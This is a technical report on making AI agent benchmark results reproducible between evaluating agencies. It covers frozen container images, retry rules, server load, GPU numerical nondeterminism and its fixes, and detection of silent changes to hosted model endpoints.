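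The protocol should identify each image by its digest, a code calculated from its contents, because an owner can attach an existing label to a new image. Epoch AI's images originally all had the label "latest". The protocol should also name the processor type, because Epoch AI offered images for ARM processors but had not tested them.

Freezing an image also preserves its faults. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier audit by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which found that a missing utility in some Terminal-Bench images crashed the Claude Code scaffold. Fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Two agencies using the same faulty images would both have reported the lower score.

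A frozen image doesn't control what an agent downloads during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running the benchmark without network access to prevent cheating. This also stops anything outside the container from changing the test. For tasks that need new packages, agencies can set up an offline mirror, a local copy of the package collection from a particular date. A mirror would also avoid download limits at public package sites. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), these limits led the developer of the Laguna models to patch some task images and marking programs.

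However, cutting off the internet changes what a test measures. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents open internet access because its maintainers believe that agents show their abilities best with all their usual tools. A mirror can't reproduce the whole web, so agencies should run such tests on the same days.

When maintainers repair a benchmark, they can use its version number to show which results are still comparable. In Terminal-Bench's scheme, a change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun the test, a change in the second means that they can regrade the saved work, and a change in the third means that they can keep the old results. The maintainers count pinning a package to one version as the third kind of change, but two agencies can safely compare their old results only if the package hadn't already changed between their tests.

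### When the machine fails

Even a well-designed setup sometimes fails. In one analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure problems such as server crashes and interrupted connections. These exclusions can bias a score, because longer tasks give a connection more time to break, so the remaining attempts may be easier ones. Rerunning the excluded attempts avoids this bias, but the agencies need to agree on which failures qualify for a rerun.

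Benchmarks differ in how they handle interrupted attempts. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces attempts stopped by a server or provider failure, but counts running out of memory or time against the agent. *EverydayBench* (2026) reruns attempts after timeouts and execution failures until one finishes without interruption.

Suppose a model tries the large data science packages in half its attempts at the Bayesian network task and runs out of memory each time. In the other half, it writes the code from scratch and succeeds. Its score is 50% if memory failures count and 100% if the agency reruns each failed attempt until one finishes. The 100% figure describes only the attempts in which the model happened to write the code from scratch.

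An agent can also damage its own environment, for example by disabling the network connection. *InfraBench* (2026) repeats runs that fail during setup but scores every run once the agent has started, so that an agent can't get another try by breaking its machine. This rule is easy to apply, but it can penalize a model for a server fault halfway through a task.

The agencies could combine these rules by rerunning an attempt only if it failed during setup, or if the logs show that the server or provider failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. All other attempts would count, including those that reached the memory or time limit. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also records the reason for every retry and reports scores with and without retries, which would let each agency check how much the other's retry decisions changed the scores.

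### Latency, load and time of day

The agencies control some of the load. When many containers run on one server, they share its network connection, which slows downloads and uses up the time limit. A protocol can fix the number of containers per server.

The speed of the server matters even more when it determines the score directly. Liu and colleagues asked agents to make scientific programs run faster and scored them on the running time saved. Timing the same finished programs again changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points. They ran all the final programs on one machine, and two agencies could also send their agents' programs to a shared machine for timing.

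The load on a hosted model is harder to control. Anthropic has noticed anecdotally that success rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but Anthropic hasn't measured the effect.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, measured variation over time, but not in an agent test. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores, and the combined cycles spanned 14 points from peak to trough. The task involved no tools, so slow downloads can't explain the result. The study found no clear cycle of exactly 24 hours, which the researchers attribute to daily patterns that differ between weekdays and weekends. It covers only one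 problem and one older model, so a current agent test could vary much more or much less.

*GardenBench* (2026) found small daily changes in the scores of all the hosted models it tested over two weeks in August 2026, with no consistent trend. Random variation in the models' answers can also cause such changes.

Anthropic suggests running tests at several times and on several days to average out the effect. Two agencies can also agree to test during the same hours, so that they face similar traffic. They should also record how long each request takes. If one agency's model responded more slowly and more of its attempts timed out, they can rerun those attempts with a longer limit and see whether the gap in scores closes.

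## Nondeterministic GPU inference

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

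A model's 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman all began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Tiny differences in arithmetic on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that ran the model caused the split. These differences affect inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers, even when the agencies agree on every prompt and setting.

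### From rounding to a different answer

A GPU stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004 at each step and rounds it to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair, after rounding, and 8 from the second. Their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010.

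Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

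Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each output is the sum of many products, often thousands. The order of addition depends on how the GPU divides the work, which in turn depends on how busy the server is.

To use a GPU efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processing units that adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch contains one row, the GPU splits it between the units, and each adds one pair. If the batch contains four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. If the GPU rounds every result to three significant digits, the row 1,000, 4, 4, 4 would total 1,010 on a quiet server, where it is processed alone, and 1,000 on a busy one.

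These differences rarely change the next token. At temperature 0, they change it only when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one hardware setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another setup gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model continued with "have" instead.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a change in batch size flips a token in this way. Across five open models and three benchmarks, a token flipped at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would have a 61% chance of staying the same, but a 1,000-token answer would have less than a 1% chance, and reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens.

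Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers rarely converge again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run searched a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed the task. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

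Many flips change only the wording of an answer, so a test may show a lot of variation in the text and little in the score.

### Why thread timing is not the main cause

A popular explanation for nondeterministic inference is that the thousands of threads a GPU runs in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results in that order. Yuan and colleagues give the same explanation, but their measurements don't depend on it.

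A server can give different answers to the same request because the request arrives alongside different requests from other users. If the server receives the same set of requests again, it gives the same answers. Thread timing affects some GPU operations, which add each result to a running total as soon as it is ready, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, normally contains no such operation. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

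Two agencies could never specify the order in which threads finish, but they can fix the batch size or use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Switching to another type of chip would not help, because servers that run models on CPUs or Google's TPUs also vary their batches.

### How different GPUs add to the variation

Even with the same batch size, two agencies may get different answers if they use different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues explain that software libraries choose different multiplication methods for different GPU models, which changes the order of addition. Each generation of NVIDIA GPUs also has its own version of the tensor core, a circuit built for matrix multiplication, and these versions round intermediate results differently, in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document.

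The number of GPUs also affects rounding. When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU computes part of a sum and the system combines the parts. Four GPUs produce different partial totals than two, and those totals round differently.

The type of GPU may have more effect on which tokens change than on the amount of variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) tested four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend chip, and found variations of similar size in the token probabilities. The variations were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so they can also affect answers at normal temperatures, where a small change in a probability can change which token the model draws.

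### How much scores change

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 configurations, which varied the GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

| Model | AIME'24 in BF16 | AIME'24 in FP32 | MATH500 in BF16 | MATH500 in FP32 |
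|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, is a standard deviation. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was much larger. On the six A100 configurations alone, scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 correct answers. Readers can easily mistake the figure for that gap because the paper's abstract mentions "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and Cooper and colleagues likewise write that accuracy varies by up to 9%.

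The standard deviation is so large partly because the test has only 30 problems. Marking each problem right or wrong by coin toss would also give about 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their scores varied more than those of the other two. They write much longer answers, so a flip has more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that their leading candidate tokens are often nearly tied. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of answer length for a single problem averaged about 9,200 tokens for the smaller DeepSeek model, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5. Under a tight output limit, a difference of thousands of tokens could decide whether the model finishes.

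At temperature 0, this variation can become a constant offset between parties. If an agency's server always groups the questions into the same batches, rerunning the test will give the same score. An agency with two A100s and a batch size of 32 would keep getting 36.7%, while one with four A100s and a batch size of 16 would keep getting 53.3%.

The offset nearly disappeared when Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged 64 runs of each problem. The same six configurations then scored between 54.2% and 55.2%, a range that random sampling alone could explain. In this experiment, the hardware changed which answers the model gave but had little or no effect on its average success rate.

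All four models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers did not test any above 70 billion. Larger models may behave differently, though Qwen3-235B's 80 answers show that size alone does not prevent the problem.

Rounding differences have more time to grow in agent tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each set of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

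Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least 1.5 points in four of the six combinations and reached 1.8 points in one. The setting also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

The study can't separate the effect of GPU arithmetic from that of the test environment, because tools can also return different results from run to run. But at temperature 0, runs of Qwen3-32B typically diverged after about 32 tokens and runs of DeepSWE-preview after about 56. At that point the agent would usually still have been writing its first response and wouldn't have used any tools, so the first difference probably came from inference. Tools may have added to the differences later.

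### Making outputs repeatable

The simplest way to remove the effect of batch size is to process one request at a time. This wastes most of a GPU's capacity, so researchers have looked for faster methods.

#### Fixing the order for every batch size

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order for every batch size. In the example with four numbers, such a batch-invariant kernel would always add them in pairs, even when giving each processing unit whole rows would be faster. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

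Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version and 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a popular program for serving models. vLLM, another popular one, has such a mode too, so evaluators no longer have to write the kernels themselves.

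Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on an 8-billion-parameter model, so a test would take about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. Zhao and colleagues measured reductions in throughput of up to 74% in vLLM with much larger models, which would make a test take almost four times as long.

#### Checking and rolling back

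Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed and then checks it. After every few dozen tokens, it recomputes those tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the GPU always adds numbers in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the system keeps them. Otherwise, it goes back to the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token there and continues.

Because flips are rare, LLM-42 repeats little work. It regenerated less than 3% of the tokens in most workloads and about 11% in the most demanding one. It also slows only the requests that need repeatable answers. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed them, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal speed of 931. SGLang's repeatable mode slowed all 11 requests and produced 415 tokens per second.

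Chu and colleagues reduce the overhead further by checking only the steps where the two leading candidates are close. Their system checked 15% to 19% of steps for two ordinary models and about 50% for a reasoning model. However, evaluators have to test each model to find the right threshold, because the system will miss some flips if the threshold is too low.

#### Padding the batch

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy tokens. For example, it might always generate text in batches of 256, even if only 200 requests are active. It processes each new prompt separately, so other prompts can't affect that step.

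CoRun lets the GPU use its normal, fast kernels. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of text generation took 19 milliseconds normally, 88 with batch-invariant kernels and 33 with CoRun. The method suits benchmarks, which can keep hundreds of requests running at once. It works badly when few requests are active, because the GPU spends most of its time on dummy tokens. In a test with a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch size exceeded 64.

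The CoRun test used 32 prompts for each of three models and generated at most eight tokens per prompt, which is too short for many flips to show up in the text. But the test also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and these matched exactly. This is much stronger evidence, since a rounding difference would normally change the probabilities long before it changed a word.

#### Using higher precision

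Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast reduces the rounding errors. It stores a model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than running the whole model in FP32, which takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16.

With LayerCast, the smaller DeepSeek model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six A100 configurations. Its scores on a set of programming problems still varied between 29.6% and 30.6%. LayerCast makes flips rare, but they can still happen because it doesn't fix the order of addition.

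A protocol that requires FP32 should also require evaluators to switch off TF32, a format with far fewer digits. Cooper and colleagues explain that modern NVIDIA GPUs often use TF32 for matrix multiplication even when the software is set to FP32. Two agencies could therefore both log FP32 while one was using TF32.

#### Fixing the order across GPU models

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse system combines higher precision with a fixed order of addition that depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. It avoids tensor cores and uses basic arithmetic instructions that give the same result on every GPU that follows the standard for them.

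It also avoids automatic tuning, which tries several methods on a GPU and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran the same tuning program on three GPU models, it chose the same method on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed one of its nine choices, so even two agencies with identical GPUs could get different methods.

ReproFuse produced bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100) in all seven tests of the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. LayerCast's results didn't match across all three GPUs in any of the tests, though the differences were tiny. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

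ReproFuse doesn't cover every operation in the model. The others, such as attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, run in ordinary FP32, and their results could still differ between GPUs. Every test ran on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models.

The best choice for two agencies depends on how much their hardware differs:

| Method | Same output at any batch size? | Same output on different GPU models? | Same output with a different number of GPUs? |
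|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |
| LLM-42 | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |
| CoRun | Yes, because it fixes the size | No | No |
| LayerCast | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers, for batches of up to 64 | Linear layers, on the three models tested | Not tested |

### What each agency can remove

Two agencies that both have the model's weights can now remove this source of variation. The most reliable way is for the protocol to require the same GPU model, number of GPUs, software versions and numerical precision, as well as batch-invariant kernels. If the agencies have different GPUs, higher precision will remove most of the variation, and ReproFuse may remove the rest for models that fit on one GPU.

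Reproducible inference doesn't require temperature 0. SGLang can generate its random numbers from a seed attached to each request, so repeating a request with the same seed gives the same answer even when the temperature is above 0. CoRun handles seeds in a similar way.

When the agencies compare outputs before the full test, they should include a few long answers, and the token probabilities if their software records them. If the answers differ, they should rule out hidden differences in the input, such as a date inserted by the chat template, before they attribute the difference to the hardware.

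To repeat its output in an agent test, a model must also receive the same input. If a tool returns the current time or lists files in a different order, the two agencies' runs may diverge even on identical servers. Freezing the environment removes many of these differences, but probably not all.

An agency that uses an ordinary hosted endpoint can't remove the variation, because the provider chooses the GPUs and kernels, and other customers' requests affect the batch size. Testing at a quiet time of day would change the typical batch size without making it constant.

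Providers could offer evaluators repeatable answers without slowing down other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 so that users can choose repeatable answers for individual requests. Until providers offer this option, agencies that use their endpoints have to average repeated runs and include the remaining variation in their tolerance.

### What identical outputs are good for

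Repeatable outputs let one agency check another's work directly. If the first agency publishes its answers, seeds and setup for all 200 tasks, the second can rerun ten of them and compare the text. If every answer matches, the two setups almost certainly agree. If one doesn't, something differs, and the agencies can look for the cause at the first token that changed. On an ordinary server, the agencies would learn much less from a mismatch, because two identical setups would often produce one too.

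However, matching outputs don't make a score more accurate, because both agencies have the same single sample. In FP32 at temperature 0, the smaller DeepSeek model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all 12 of Yuan and colleagues' configurations. At temperature 0.7, it averaged about 54% over 64 runs. Two agencies that each tested it once at temperature 0 would have agreed on a score about 11 points below that average. Both the difference in temperature and the luck of a single sample may contribute to the gap.

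Sharing seeds also produces less evidence. If both agencies testing for hacking skill run each of the 200 tasks five times with the same five seeds, they have only 1,000 separate attempts between them, instead of the 2,000 they would have with different seeds.

The agencies can check whether their setups match by using the same seeds for a small set of tasks. For the main test, they can use different seeds to get independent results that they can compare and combine.

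## Changes in the serving stack and the model version

A hosted model's provider chooses more than the GPUs, and can even change which model runs under the same name. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) were monitoring the endpoint for *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and saw its answers change, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed the cause. An agency that kept using the old name without reading the changelog would have reported the new model's score under the old model's name.

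### What lies behind an endpoint name

The serving stack is the software and hardware that turns a request into an answer. A provider can change any part of it, or the model itself, without changing the model's name.

| Part | What a provider may change | Possible effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tune the model or replace it | The agency tests a different model |
| Numerical precision | Store the weights in fewer bits to save money (quantization) | Small errors build up over long answers |
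| Chat template | Join the messages into one text differently | The model reads a format it didn't learn in training |
| Tool-call parser | Recognize tool requests in the model's text differently | Valid tool requests fail |
| Output and context limits | Allow shorter answers or shorter inputs | The server cuts off answers or documents |
| Routing | Send requests to other servers | Some requests reach a faulty server |
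| Safety filters | Block more requests, or pass them to another model | Refusals rise, or another model answers |

Some of these parts are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host its open gpt-oss models, explains that the models use their own conversation format, so hosts have to translate ordinary requests into it. A mistake in the translation will at least make the model worse at using tools. The models can also call a tool in the middle of their reasoning, so hosts have to keep that reasoning and send it back to the model with the tool's result. OpenAI released most of the weights only in MXFP4, a four-bit number format so new that hosts had to adapt their software.

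### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a model would solve 62% of hacking tasks on a server that works correctly, but one agency's host cuts off long answers and so turns one success in ten into a failure. That agency's score will average 55.8%. Random error will typically move the score by at most 1.6 points with 1,000 attempts and at most 0.16 points with 100,000, but the extra attempts will not reduce the 6.2-point error caused by the host.

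The 6.2 points are a party offset if only one agency uses the faulty host, and a shared bias if both do.

### The same open model on different hosts

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider affects results by running several open models through many providers and keeping everything else the same. It ran GPQA-Diamond four times on each endpoint and found differences between providers for every model. It calls the provider the biggest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open models, although it makes a similar claim about scaffolds in agent tests.

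Many of the faults were mundane. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once, which lowered their scores substantially because Epoch AI counted the remaining errors as wrong answers. Others returned empty or incomplete answers well within the token limit. Some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Epoch AI had to exclude some providers from the gpt-oss-120b test because they didn't allow the more than 32,000 tokens the model needed.

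Rerunning requests deals with the rejected ones but won't help with a low output limit, because the server will cut off the next long answer too. The agencies can spot this fault by checking how the answers end. A lost setting is harder to notice. When Epoch AI called gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, the reasoning effort setting didn't reach the model correctly. All the answers looked normal, but the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

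Hosts also served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. Providers usually fix such bugs over time, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out. Willison (2025) describes a comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts that went out of date in the same month the model was released, because several vendors fixed their endpoints after the first run.

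### Comparing endpoints with a reference deployment

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to measure these differences regularly. The index compares each endpoint with a reference deployment, a copy of the model that the firm runs from the official weights with a published configuration. For gpt-oss-120b, the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the exact version of SGLang, the precision of each part of the model, and the parsers for reasoning and tool calls. Another agency could build nearly the same system from this list.

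The index combines three tests:

| Test | Questions | Repeats | Common reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (BFCL) | 500 | 3 | Limits on tools, faulty parsing or formatting |
| Hard academic questions (HLE) | 250 | 10 | Short output limits, reduced reasoning, low precision |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 25 | 10 | Short context windows, cut-off inputs, empty answers |

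For each test, the firm divides the endpoint's score by the reference score, and the index is the average of the three ratios. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. Such an endpoint would still have an index of about 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. An agency planning an agent test should therefore check the tool-calling result separately.

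An endpoint is at "reference parity" if the 95% confidence interval around its result includes 100%. The firm calculates the interval from the variation between repeats on both the endpoint and the reference. Noisier results widen the interval and make parity easier to reach, which matters when using the rule as a tolerance.

The results depended heavily on the model. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the hard academic questions. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints scored about the same as the reference. On GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, so a low token count is a warning sign that is easy to check.

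In November, the firm released version 1.1, a minor upgrade that narrowed the intervals for the long-document test and added more models. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 hosts under this version. Ten have an index between 97% and 104%, and three are between 90% and 93%. Together AI is at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. If scores on a hacking test fell in the same proportion, a model that should score 62% would score about 48% on Google Vertex.

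Amazon Bedrock has the highest index, at 104%, even though the effort setting was lost in Epoch AI's earlier test. Amazon may have fixed the problem, or it may have affected only requests sent through OpenRouter. An agency shouldn't choose a host based on an old comparison. Artificial Analysis dates every result and describes it as a snapshot, because providers can change their systems at any time.

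A typical benchmark would probably show smaller gaps than the index does, because the firm chose questions that separate endpoints well. The reference is a single careful deployment and may have faults of its own. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly higher than the reference, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Three faults in a closed model

Outsiders can't build a reference deployment of a closed model, so they depend on the developer to find and report faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an unusually detailed report of this kind, describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The model names didn't change during that time.

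The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

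Suppose that sending a request to the wrong server halved a model's chance of solving a single-request task. During the worst hour, a model that normally scored 62% would have averaged 57% through Anthropic's own endpoint and 62% through Bedrock, even if the agencies had used identical requests and settings.

An agency's share of misrouted requests could have been well above or below 16%, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. In an agent test, one misrouted request could therefore have affected most of a task. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

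The second bug, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer could contain Thai characters, and a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The third bug came from a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. An operation that should have found the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

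Anthropic's own evaluations didn't capture the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. This suggests that agencies could miss similar faults if they rely on a small benchmark. It also suggests that the bugs may have changed benchmark scores only a little, though Anthropic gives no figures for this effect.

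### Checking a host before the test

The developer of an open model can publish tests that show whether a host runs it properly. Kimi did this after its own endpoint and other companies' endpoints performed very differently on one benchmark, and it then found similar differences across many hosts. Its Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that the host enforces the right limits on settings such as temperature, and the host must pass all these checks before the benchmarks begin.

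Each benchmark tests for a particular kind of fault. A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether image input works at all, and a longer one checks how the host prepares different kinds of images. Problems from a mathematics competition require very long answers, which reveal quantization damage and memory bugs that don't show up in short answers. A tool-calling test checks whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format. The last benchmark, a full software test, isn't public because it depends on a special test environment.

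The verifier needs only ordinary access to the endpoint, but Kimi's own trial took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An agency also needs the developer's official scores for comparison, such as 98.4% on the mathematics problems. Any fault in Kimi's own endpoint would become part of the standard, and a pass doesn't cover changes the host makes afterward.

OpenAI's compatibility test for gpt-oss is much lighter. It sends requests that require tools, then checks whether the model picks the right tool and whether the response has the right format. A good host should have no invalid requests and should score above 90% on both the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of several attempts and the share that succeed in all of them. OpenAI cautions that passing doesn't guarantee accurate answers and recommends running benchmarks too.

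### Detecting changes from log probabilities

Running a benchmark every hour would quickly become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method sends the letter "x" and requests one token.

Along with the token, some endpoints return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because of batch size and other effects of GPU arithmetic, so the method compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier set of responses, bᵢ is the average in the later set, and n is the number of different tokens observed, then

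S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The method checks whether S is unusually large by mixing the two sets of responses, splitting them at random many times and calculating S for each split. If few random splits give an S as large as the original, the endpoint has probably changed.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, this method could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts far fewer parameters, was harder to detect.

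They then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, two agencies that test the same endpoint six months apart have about a one in three chance of a change in between. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only large shifts. But no provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The rate also varied widely by company, with 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

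The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that answered a request, only 164 (23%) returned them. A provider can also block the method by refusing requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own endpoint.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that nearly all realistic changes alter the first token's probabilities. That is plausible for changes to the weights, but a lower output limit or a broken tool-call parser would not affect the first token. Both were among the main causes of low scores in the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The method could also easily miss a routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests. A harmless change of GPU can trigger it, and S doesn't show whether a benchmark score would change.

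### Detecting changes from the answers alone

In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model without using log probabilities. They look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature 0, tiny rounding differences decide which token appears, so an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one of the two clearly more likely, and that token then appears every time.

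Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent each endpoint up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each, and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they recorded 50 answers to each of up to five of these prompts, then sent each prompt three times a day. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, including one that Together AI had switched from Mistral to Ministral.

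The table compares both methods with two older ones. The detection score is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Yearly cost | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
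| Prompts with near-tied answers | Temperature 0 and a visible first token | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | Text only | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text only | $332 | 0.88 |

The near-tie result comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. At temperature 0, the comparison of longer answers reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

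The method requires temperature 0, which is a serious restriction because some of the newest models from Anthropic and Google no longer let users set the temperature. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, since the first visible token comes only after the reasoning finishes. The researchers studied only cheap endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the most capable closed models. For those, agencies may have to rely on benchmark questions or comparisons of longer answers.

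### What a protocol can require

A protocol can set five requirements for the serving stack, but an agency that uses an endpoint can verify only some of them.

| Requirement | Agency with the weights | Agency using an endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version of the model | Can check the files | Can request it, but relies on the host to serve it |
| Hash of the weights | Can calculate it | Relies on the host |
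| Record of the configuration | Can inspect it | Can test a few settings and relies on the host for the rest |
| Tests in the same period | Can verify it from both agencies' logs | Can verify it from both agencies' logs |
| Check prompts before and after | Can run them | Can run them, but they miss some changes |

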